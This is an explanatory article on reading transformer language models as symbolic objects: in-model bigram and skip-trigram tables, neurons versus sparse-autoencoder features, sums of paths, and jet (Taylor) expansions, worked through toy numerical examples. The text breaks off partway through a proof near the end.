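# Extracting readable n-gram tables, rules and programs from transformer language models

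## What a transformer computes and what counts as a symbolic description of it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. Developers train it on text rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers know exactly what arithmetic the network performs but mostly do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

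One response is to rewrite parts of the computation in symbolic form, as separate items (words, table entries, rules, lines of a program) that a person can look up and check one at a time. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, use only the model's weights to produce tables of two- and three-token patterns. To judge these tables, a reader needs to know what the network does with a token.

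### From token to prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Our example is an invented toy transformer with one attention block and one MLP block, which processes the text "pay at". Its vectors have only two entries, and the next token can only be "least", "once" or "home". Real models follow the same steps with thousands of entries per vector and dozens of blocks.

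**Embedding.** A lookup table gives each token a vector. The vector for "at" might be (4, 0). The token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every block adds its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream after layer i as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output and r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding.

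**Attention.** Attention blocks move information between positions. Weight matrices turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at "at" with the key at an earlier position gives a score, here 1.1 for "pay" and 0 for "at" itself. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving proportions of 0.75 and 0.25. The block then mixes the values in those proportions and maps the mixture back into the stream. If "pay" supplies (2, 0) and "at" supplies (−2, 4), the block adds 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (−2, 4) = (1, 1), and the stream at "at" becomes (5, 1). A real attention block runs many such units, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head does two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine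 which token the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves.

**MLP.** The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applies a nonlinear function to get a number, its activation. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a neuron with activation 2 and output vector (1, 0) adds (2, 0), which changes the stream from (5, 1) to (7, 1).

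**Layer normalisation** rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size before any block or the output step reads it. The Llama models use a simple version, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries (ignoring learned scaling factors). For (7, 1) that root is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the output step reads (1.4, 0.2).

**Unembedding.** Each vocabulary token also has an output vector, and the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream is the token's logit, or score. If the output vectors are (2, 1) for "least", (1, 3) for "once" and (0, 5) for "home", the logits are 3, 2 and 1. A final softmax turns them into probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

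The normalisation step complicates the description because it makes the effect of any one contribution on the logits depend on all the others. The embedding (4, 0) on its own would have a divisor of 2.83, but as part of the final sum it has a divisor of 5, because the attention and MLP outputs enter the same calculation. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations because neighbouring weights can absorb it "up to a variable scaling". That is correct, but the remaining scaling changes from text to text.

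A similar tangle sits inside the network. Chen and colleagues write the state after block ℓ as

h_ℓ = h₀ + γ₁(h₀) + γ₂(h₁) + … + γ_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h₀ is the embedding and γ_j is what block j computes. The outputs simply add up. The inputs do not come apart so easily, since each block reads a sum of everything before it and then does something nonlinear to that sum.

### One bigram, stored two ways

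An n-gram model is a much older and simpler way to predict text, dating back to Claude Shannon in 1948. It is a table that lists the probability of each possible next token for every context of n − 1 tokens. A bigram table (n = 2) has a row for "at", with an entry for "least". If a toy corpus contains "at" 1,000 times, followed by "least" 500 times, "home" 300 times and "once" 200 times, that entry is 0.5. The model predicts the next token by looking up the row for the context. The association between "at" and "least" can be removed by changing that entry and rescaling its row, without affecting other rows. Chen and colleagues describe the table as storing knowledge in the same layout it uses to compute.

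A transformer does not store a separate entry for each pair of tokens. The closest equivalent to a bigram table is what Elhage and colleagues call a zero-layer transformer, which has only an embedding and an unembedding. Its bigram scores are the entries of the matrix product W_U W_E, the unembedding matrix times the embedding matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of 1,000 entries, the two matrices hold 100 million numbers, while their product has 2.5 billion entries. Most of the scores therefore cannot vary independently. Lowering the score of "least" after "at" means changing either the vector for "at", which also shifts the scores of "once" and "home", or the output vector of "least", which also shifts its score after other tokens. In a full transformer, the blocks also contribute to the prediction, through weights that are used in millions of other contexts.

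One can still fill in a bigram table from a network by running each token through a chosen part of it and recording the logits. The result is an in-model n-gram table, as opposed to a corpus table, which comes from counting text. The simplest part to choose is the direct path, which goes from embedding to unembedding without passing through any block. In the toy network, "at" enters as (4, 0), normalisation turns it into (1.41, 0), and the logits for "least", "once" and "home" are 2.83, 1.41 and 0, which give probabilities of about 77, 19 and 4.5 per cent.

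The three figures for "least" after "at" differ because they measure different things. In the corpus, "least" follows "at" 50 per cent of the time, which is a fact about the text and does not depend on the network. The direct path alone gives "least" 77 per cent. This need not match the corpus frequency, because other routes through the network also predict bigrams. The network's actual prediction after "pay at", which combines all the routes, is 67 per cent. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the direct path often seems to supply the pairs that general grammatical rules do not cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

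Chen and colleagues see two advantages to in-model tables. Building them requires no prepared text to run through the model, and it avoids artefacts from fitting an n-gram model to data. The tables contain recognisable language. In OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, "at least" was among the ten highest-scoring in-model bigrams at the end of training.

Attention adds patterns of three tokens. A head that moves information from "pay" to "at" can make "once" more likely as the next token, whether or not other words stand between "pay" and "at". Elhage and colleagues call this pattern, "A … B, then C", a skip-trigram. They showed that a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a bigram table plus a set of skip-trigram tables.

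### Neurons and features

A description of a transformer could refer to the network's internal parts instead of using tables of tokens. MLP neurons seem the obvious parts to use, since each has its own activation and output vector. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early studies found that neurons often matched recognisable concepts. Researchers then found polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two projects from 2023. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and a project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per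 cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. A single neuron would then help represent many concepts. A rule such as "if neuron 512 is active, predict *least*" would be unreadable, because the neuron's activity could indicate any of several unrelated concepts.

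A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes a hidden vector x and computes a long list of feature activations,

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned and g is a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. For example, suppose that the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3.1, 4) then needs only one feature: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with an error of (0.1, 0). If that direction turns out to be active on phrases about minimum amounts, a person can label it so and use the label in a rule. Real dictionaries are much larger. Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many features as the vector has entries.

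The error of (0.1, 0) matters because the network still uses whatever the features fail to reconstruct, but the description omits it. Arora and colleagues list other defects, including splitting, where one concept spreads over several features.

They also dispute the premise that neurons are worse than autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons mostly used the MLP's output vector, whose individual entries have no special meaning, instead of the neurons' activations. Using activations made the circuits (the sets of units that suffice for a given behaviour) about 100 times smaller. In Llama 3.1 8B, around 200 neurons nearly reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The parents are", with all other neurons held at their average values. A circuit of autoencoder features is about the same size.

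In late 2026, Tigges and colleagues reported that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role, or one that clearly dominates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same word in both settings. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

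Neurons now look more useful for describing a model than was once claimed, but a description made of readable neurons can still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their loss (prediction error) to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This is consistent with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, which account for one narrow behaviour rather than the whole prediction. A neuron-by-neuron description of everything a large model does on a single token would be far too long to read, so a readable description has to select or group neurons.

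### Four kinds of object, and what to ask of them

Researchers extract four kinds of symbolic object from transformers. For each kind, we can ask what it is computed from, which inputs it covers, and what it leaves out.

| Object | Computed from | Inputs covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words read from a hidden state, e.g. "least" halfway through the network | The residual stream during one run, and the output step | The text of that run | Most of what later blocks do |
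| N-gram table, e.g. "at", then "least" | The weights along chosen paths, or counts in a corpus | Every context of one or two tokens, if exhaustive | Longer contexts and all other paths |
| Rules over features, e.g. "on if a payment word came earlier" | Weights, plus features learned from activations | Texts in which the named features occur | Reconstruction error and weaker interactions |
| Program, e.g. "find the last open bracket and close it" | A small transformer, usually one trained on a single task | Every input the task allows | Behaviour outside the task |

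What a description is computed from limits what its success can show. If a table computed from a corpus predicts a model's next token very well, that is evidence that the table and the model behave alike on that text, but it doesn't show that the network contains anything like the table.

An exhaustive bigram table has a row for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that almost never occur. It also treats each token as if nothing came before it, which in normal use is true only at the start of a text. Its full coverage of the vocabulary can therefore be misleading when it makes the table seem more general than a reading taken from one sentence.

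The remainder, which is what an object leaves out, can be large. In the toy network, the direct path gives "least", "once" and "home" logits of 2.83, 1.41 and 0, while the full network gives 3, 2 and 1. The remainders are therefore 0.17, 0.59 and 1, so the direct path accounts for nearly all of the logit for "least" and none of the logit for "home". Chen and colleagues expect large remainders in their bigram tables because a language model does far more than predict from the previous token, and they defend the tables as isolating one coherent part of the computation. That is a fair defence of the table as an account of one path, but anyone using it to predict the model's output has to measure the remainder first.

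## Writing the network as a sum of paths

The direct path is one of many routes from a token to the logits. If the whole network were a sum of such routes, each with its own table, the tables together would fully account for the logits. This decomposition is exact if every block is linear.

### The exact case

Suppose that each block only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so that γ_ℓ(x) = A_ℓ x, and that the network has no layer normalisation. Because a block adds its output to the residual stream, it turns x into x + A_ℓ x, or (I + A_ℓ)x, where I is the identity matrix. With two blocks, an embedding matrix E and an unembedding matrix U, the whole network is

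U(I + A₂)(I + A₁)E = UE + UA₁E + UA₂E + UA₂A₁E.

Each term on the right is a path. UE is the direct path, UA₁E goes through block 1 only, UA₂E goes through block 2 only, and UA₂A₁E goes through both.

The same thing works with single numbers. Let the stream start at 1, let block 1 multiply by 0.5 and let block 2 multiply by 2. Block 1 reads 1 and adds 0.5, giving 1.5. Block 2 reads 1.5 and adds 3, giving 4.5. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same total:

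(1 + 2)(1 + 0.5) = 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5.

The direct path contributes 1, the path through block 1 alone contributes 0.5, the path through block 2 alone contributes 2, and the path through both blocks contributes 1. The expansion splits block 2's output of 3 into 2 from the embedding and 1 from block 1.

A path can enter or skip each of the L blocks, so there are 2^L paths. Chen and colleagues write the network as the sum of U W_S E over all subsets S of the blocks, where W_S is the product of the matrices in S. Each path is then a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table that one can study separately. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, suggests measuring a path's importance by the size of W_S. But size can mislead, because paths can cancel. If block 2 multiplied by −1 instead of 2, the four terms would be 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5,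 and the output would be 0.

A single nonlinear block can break the expansion. If block 2 squares its input, which is the embedding (1) plus block 1's output (0.5), it returns 2.25. Squaring the two parts separately gives 1 and 0.25, which add up to only 1.25. The missing 1 is the cross term 2 × 1 × 0.5, which depends on both parts and belongs to neither path. The network's output is 1 + 0.5 + 2.25, and the last term can't be split between the two paths without a rule for dividing the cross term between them.

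### The paths in image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie introduced the idea of a network as a collection of 2ⁿ paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They studied residual networks for classifying images, whose blocks also add their outputs to a running total, and wanted to know whether the paths depend on one another.

Veit and colleagues first tested the effect of deleting blocks from trained networks. In a 54-block network that classified small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, deleting any single block made almost no difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. VGG, an older design without skip connections, fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. This fits the path view, because deleting a block from a residual network leaves half of the paths intact, while deleting a layer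 from VGG breaks its only path. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand, and the error was still only around 0.2. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually. They concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose combined answer gets slightly worse with each model removed.

Veit and colleagues then measured which paths matter during training. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how much a small change in an earlier number would change the result. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, then passed the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others. They took 1,000 measurements for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95 per cent of all paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient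 came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. They also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that its paths were about that short. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for the full network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues show that the paths in the gradient experiment are terms in the expansion of the network's derivative. The derivative of a residual block is I + Dγ_ℓ, where Dγ_ℓ is the derivative of what the block computes. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole network is the product of these factors, which expands into 2^L terms even when the blocks are nonlinear. Because the terms add up to the derivative of the output and not to the output itself, the experiment is not evidence that the output is a sum of 2⁵⁴ small computations, most of them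 negligible.

The squaring example shows the difference. The derivative of the square at 1.5 is 3, so the network's derivative is

(1 + 3)(1 + 0.5) = 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.

That gives four gradient paths, although the output, 3.75, has only three separate terms. The gradient paths also depend on the blocks they skip. The path that skips block 1 and enters block 2 contributes 3 to the derivative, but it would contribute 2 without block 1, which moved the stream from 1 to 1.5. In a linear network, the derivative is the same everywhere and the forward and gradient paths coincide, which may be why they are easy to confuse. In a nonlinear network, as Chen and colleagues point out, the number of separate forward terms grows only linearly with depth, with one term for the embedding and one for each block.

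The deletion experiments did involve forward computation, so they are better evidence about the output. However, deleting a block also changes the input to every later block. Trained image networks tolerate this surprisingly well, but the results do not provide a way to assign each path a share of the output.

### One attention layer

Attention is much closer to the exact case than a general nonlinear block is. Elhage and colleagues used this in transformers with attention blocks but no MLPs or layer normalisation. Adding one attention layer to the bigram table W_U W_E introduces only one nonlinear step, the softmax over the attention scores.

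Their trick is to imagine running the model twice. On the first run, one records the attention proportions. On the second, one holds them at the recorded values. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the brackets multiply out as before. For the token at position i,

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j,

where t_j is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token stands at position j, and A^h_ij is the proportion of attention that head h at position i gives to position j. The first term is the direct path. Every other term is a path from an earlier token (or from the current one) through a single head.

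Two matrices describe each head, one for each of its two jobs. The query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the information comes from, and the output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what moves. Both act on vectors, which nobody can read. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding turns them into tables over tokens:

- W_U W_OV W_E has an entry for each pair of an attended token and a possible next token, giving the effect on the next token's logit.
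- W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E has an entry for each pair of a current token and an earlier token, giving the attention score.

We can do this for the toy network from the previous section, with its MLP and normalisation removed. On the text "pay at", the head at "at" gives 0.75 of its attention to "pay" and 0.25 to "at". The value from "pay" is (2, 0), and its output-value entries for "least", "once" and "home" are 4, 2 and 0. The value from "at" is (−2, 4), and its entries for the same three words are 0, 10 and 20.

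| Path | "least" | "once" | "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "at" | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Through the head from "pay", 0.75 × (4, 2, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Through the head from "at", 0.25 × (0, 10, 20) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total logits | 11 | 8 | 5 |

Adding the vectors first, (4, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1), and then multiplying by the output vectors gives the same totals. The 3 in the second row is the strength of the skip-trigram "pay … at, then least" in this text. Elhage and colleagues coined the term by analogy with "skip-gram", which Mikolov and colleagues had used in a paper on word embeddings.

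### What the tables contained

Elhage and colleagues trained small models, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and searched the expanded matrices for large entries. Many of the skip-trigrams they found involve copying. For example, their tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front of it, but splits the word into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, as after an opening quotation mark. Some heads had learned the skip-trigram "Ralph … R, then alph". When a bare "R" appears later in the text than the full name, these heads attend back to the name and predict "alph".

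Other entries make sense only with outside knowledge. For example, "Israel … K, then nes" spells the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Elhage and colleagues estimated how common copying was from the eigenvalues of each head's expanded output-value matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying, which agreed with their reading of the tables. They did not consider the measure conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

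The tables also revealed mistakes that the architecture forces on the model. A head can store a skip-trigram "A … B, then C" only as the product of two numbers, how much B attends to A and how much A raises C. Neither number depends on all three tokens. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". To use invented values, "in" gives 0.5 of its attention to an earlier "keep", "at" gives it 0.4, and "keep" raises "mind" by 6 and "bay" by 5. The head then also raises "bay" by 2.5 after "keep in" and "mind" by 2.4 after "keep at".

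| Current token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In this example, it raises "mind" after "at" more than it raises "bay". It cannot remove the wrong entries without weakening the right ones. The direct path can help by lowering "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, including those about ships in a bay. Other heads can also compensate. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the expanded weights, though they chose their most striking examples by hand and did not measure how much the errors reduced the model's accuracy.

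A user who saw a small model write "keep at mind" would not know why. The two matrices give a symbolic description that explains the mistake and predicts which others the same head will tend to make.

Each expanded matrix, like the full bigram table, has around 2.5 billion entries. A one-layer model with twelve heads has 24 such matrices, or about 60 billion entries in total. They can be stored compactly because a head of 64 dimensions only produces matrices that factor into two thin ones, of 50,000 by 64 and 64 by 50,000. One can keep the factors and compute entries as needed. The same factoring reduces the eigenvalue calculation to a 64-by-64 matrix. Reading the entries is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. They see no algorithmic mystery left, but nobody can hold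 all the contents in their head. One way to shorten the list is to state the patterns over features instead of tokens, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) does.

### What fixing the attention pattern hides

The description "a bigram table plus skip-trigrams" is exact only while the attention proportions stay fixed, but they change from text to text. A head's proportions sum to 1 across the positions it can attend to, so when one token gets more attention, the others get less.

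In the toy network, inserting a word with the same attention score as "pay", as in "pay rent at", changes the proportions to 0.43 for "pay", 0.43 for "rent" and 0.14 for "at". The skip-trigram "pay … at, then least" now adds 1.7 instead of 3 to the logit of "least", although no weight has changed. If "at" is the first token in the text, the head can attend only to "at". The logits become 8, 14 and 20, and the model's top prediction switches from "least" to "home".

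A head could use this competition as a switch. It could give a very high score to some token that appears only in legal documents, and write nothing when it attends to that token. Its other skip-trigrams would then vanish in legal documents. Someone who read the table one entry at a time would miss this, because no single entry shows the effect. A one-layer model can therefore compute things that no fixed list of skip-trigrams can.

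The two tables completely record the head's weights, but the strength of a skip-trigram varies with the text, and calculating it requires the query-key scores of every token in that text. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the competition between tokens for a head's attention changes the prediction, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

### Two layers and more

With two attention layers, the expansion is a product of two brackets. If each layer has 12 heads, each bracket has 13 terms (12 heads and one skip), so the product has 13 × 13 = 169 paths. One is the direct path, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads on one of these 144 paths a virtual attention head, because the pair behaves like a single head with its own attention pattern and output-value matrix. For example, if both heads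 attend to the previous token, the pair brings information from two tokens back.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had already derived this structure for any depth in *Attention is not all you need* (2021). They write the output of an attention-only network, apart from a constant, as a sum of terms P_path X W_path. Here X holds the input vectors, P_path is the product of the attention patterns along the path, and W_path is the product of the weights along it. Of the two path factors, only P_path depends on the text. With L layers of H heads each, there are (H + 1)^L paths.

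Both groups tested how much the longer paths contribute and found that they contribute little. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and pick out the points on the edge of a cloud. They then made predictions from randomly sampled paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. This is partly because attention averages over positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions increasingly similar. Because the test scores each path length separately, a long path that corrects the errors of short ones would appear useless.

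Elhage and colleagues avoided that problem by removing paths from an otherwise intact model. They saved all the attention patterns, then ran the model repeatedly with them held fixed, each time letting the heads read the outputs saved from the previous run. This limits how many heads a path can pass through, and the change in loss between runs measures how much the longer paths contribute. In their two-layer model, the virtual heads changed the loss only slightly. They suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

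It would be wrong to conclude that the layers barely interact. The most important interaction in the two-layer model was in the attention patterns, which the expansion of the logits takes as given. The model had induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose that a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and has just reached "Mr" again. The mechanism has two steps:

1. At "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes into the stream that "Mr" came before.
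2. At the second "Mr", a head in the second layer looks for positions where the stream has that mark. It finds "Dursley" and raises its logit.

In the sum of paths, this appears as a single-head path from "Dursley" to the prediction "Dursley", with a high attention proportion. The first-layer head does not appear on the path, but without it the second-layer head would not attend to the right token. Explaining the high proportion requires expanding the attention score too. Elhage and colleagues did this by substituting the first layer's outputs into both the query and the key. They also checked the mechanism on random tokens repeated several times, where ordinary word statistics do not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

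### Where the exact method stops

The largest obstacle in ordinary transformers is the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function, so, as with the squaring block, a neuron's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to each part. The expansion works on either side of the nonlinearity but not across it. In a one-layer model with an attention block followed by an MLP, one can calculate exactly how much each token raises or lowers a neuron's input, given the attention pattern. After the nonlinearity, the effect of the last MLP's neurons on the logits is a simple table, if one leaves out the final normalisation. Elhage and colleagues estimated that without understanding the MLPs, they could account for less than the remaining third of the parameters, because many attention heads work together with MLP blocks.

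Layer normalisation causes less damage, but it affects every path. It divides the vector by its size, which rescales all the paths through a given normalisation by the same amount. In the toy example, the stream (5, 1) is divided by 3.6, which shrinks every row of the table of paths equally and keeps their proportions the same. If "at" stands alone, the stream is (2, 4) and the divisor is 3.2. The direct path from "at" to "least" therefore contributes 2.2 in the first text and 2.5 in the second, so a table that covers all texts has no single correct value for it. In deeper models, paths through different layers also have different divisors, and Elhage and colleagues note that this makes it hard to compare their importance.

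Even if every block were linear, there would be too many paths to list. GPT-Neo-2.7B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues study, has 32 layers, each with an attention unit and an MLP. Counting each layer as one block gives 2³² paths, or about 4.3 billion. Counting the units separately gives 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, which would take almost 600 years to evaluate at a billion paths per second. Splitting attention into heads increases the number further.

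One way to keep the number of terms manageable is to give up on end-to-end paths. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a path expansion, for a small two-layer transformer with MLPs, that stops at the input to each block. That input is an exact sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier blocks, so each term is a connection from one block to another. The four blocks and the unembedding have 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 connections between them, if attention is not divided into queries, keys and the weighted sum. By the same count, a model with 64 blocks would have 2,145. However, a connection shows only which block feeds which, not how an input token affects an output token, so it cannot be used to fill in an n-gram table.

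*DePass* (2025) instead follows separate parts of the stream through a particular run, passing them through each attention, MLP and normalisation step alongside the original computation. This breaks down one text at a time. Chen and colleagues get tables that cover the whole vocabulary by keeping only a few of the end-to-end paths and using Taylor polynomials to separate the contributions at each nonlinear step.

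## Expanding through the nonlinear parts with Taylor polynomials

The previous section described a block that squares its input. Given the sum of 1 (the embedding) and 0.5 (block 1's output), it returned 2.25, including a cross term of 1 that belonged to neither part. Getting end-to-end paths through such a block requires a rule for dividing its output. Chen and colleagues take their rule from Taylor polynomials.

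### Jets

A Taylor polynomial estimates a function at one point from its value and derivatives at another:

J^k f(x₀)(x) = f(x₀) + Df(x₀)(x − x₀) + ½ D²f(x₀)(x − x₀)² + … + (1/k!) D^k f(x₀)(x − x₀)^k.

The formula estimates a function's value at x, the variate, from its value and derivatives at x₀, the centre. The order k is the highest degree kept. For the squaring function with centre 1 and variate 1.5, the estimate is 1 at order 0, 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 at order 1, and 2 + 0.5² = 2.25 at order 2. The order 2 estimate is exact because squaring is a polynomial of degree 2. For vectors, the formula is the same except that Df(x₀) is a matrix and the higher derivatives are larger arrays.

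The jet of order k is this polynomial treated as an object that one can add, scale and feed into other functions. In a transformer, the centre and the variate can be functions of the input text, so the jet is also a function of the text. One can write this function down from the weights before choosing any text.

### Splitting a function of a sum

Suppose that a block computes f and reads the sum x̄ = x₁ + … + x_N. The method rests on a lemma that uses each part as a centre:

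f(x̄) ≈ w₁ J^k f(x₁)(x̄) + … + w_N J^k f(x_N)(x̄).

The jet weights w₁, …, w_N are non-negative and sum to 1. Every jet on the right has the whole sum as its variate, so each one estimates the same quantity, f(x̄), and the weights average these estimates. In a linear network, each path instead supplies a different part of the output.

The difference matters when one reads the terms as contributions. For the squaring block, whose true output is 2.25, different choices of order and weights give these terms:

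| Order | Weights | Term centred on the embedding | Term centred on block 1's output | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.025 | 0.225 | 0 |

At order 2 both estimates are already correct, so the remainder is zero whatever the weights, and the weights alone determine the split between the two terms. In the last row the embedding term makes up 90 per cent of the block's output, but the row above has a different split and fits the block just as well. A small remainder therefore shows that the terms add up to the output, but not that the split between them is meaningful.

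The same thing happens in a linear block. The first-order jet of Ax at x₁ is Ax₁ + Ax₂, which is the whole output. Chen and colleagues note in the 2024 version that recovering the paths of the linear expansion requires reorganising the terms. Collecting the terms containing x₁ from all the jets gives Ax₁ with a total weight of 1. For the squaring block at order 2, the same regrouping just brings back the cross term.

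### A ReLU neuron

ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron receives 3 from one part of the stream and −1 from another, its input is their sum, 2, and its output is also 2.

At order 1, the jet centred on 3 is 3 + 1 × (2 − 3) = 2. The jet centred on −1 is 0, because the function and its derivative are both zero there. Weights of (1, 0) give the exact answer, 2, while equal weights give 1. At order 0, the two jets are 3 and 0, and equal weights give 1.5, which is closer to the exact answer than the 1 obtained at order 1.

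Chen and colleagues show that for almost every pair of inputs, some choice of weights makes the first-order expansion of a ReLU exact. But the right weights depend on the sign of the inputs' sum. If the inputs are 3 and −5, the sum is negative, so the neuron is off and the weights must be (0, 1). Choosing the weights therefore requires already knowing whether the neuron is on, which is most of what the expansion was supposed to explain. At order 0, there may be no suitable weights. For example, inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 7, which is not a weighted average of 3 and 4.

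They also state, as a second lemma, that residual networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs have exact first-order expansions. With the parts as centres, this requires separate weights for every neuron, but their algorithm has only one weight per centre. For example, if one neuron receives 3 and −1 from the two parts and another receives −1 and 3, both should output 2. The jet at the first part gives (2, 0) and the jet at the second gives (0, 2), so their weighted average is (2w₁, 2w₂), which cannot be (2, 2) because the weights sum to 1.

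### How much the lemma guarantees

The full lemma has an error term O(r^(k+1)), where r is the largest of the products w_i‖x_i − x̄‖, each of which is a centre's weight times its distance from the sum. The error shrinks at least as fast as r^(k+1) as r goes to zero, so the guarantee is useful only where r can be small.

If two or more centres have fixed, positive weights, r can go to zero only if every part approaches the sum. If all N parts equalled the sum, the sum would be N times itself, so the sum and every part would have to be zero. With two parts, the distance from x₁ to x₁ + x₂ is the length of x₂. The estimate centred on x₁ (3 in the example) is therefore reliable if x₂ (−1) is small, and the estimate centred on x₂ is reliable if x₁ is small.

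The guarantee therefore covers only inputs whose parts are all close to zero. In their conference slides for *Jet Expansions*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) restrict the lemma to a "sufficiently small interaction radius", meaning a small r. Real models are far outside this range. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the length of GPT-2 Medium's residual stream at the first token of a text. Attention in layer 3 increases it from about 500 to 3,600, so that one attention output must be at least about 3,100 long.

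Layer normalisation makes the problem worse. Shrinking all the parts a thousandfold does not change the normalised vector, so it does not reduce the error. The lemma also assumes a function that is smooth everywhere, but normalisation is undefined at zero without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

If one centre gets all the weight, the lemma reduces to an ordinary Taylor expansion around that centre, which works well if the other parts of the sum are small.

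There is also a gap in the last step of the proof, which runs as follows:

1. The weights sum to 1, so f(y) equals the weighted sum of N copies of itself.
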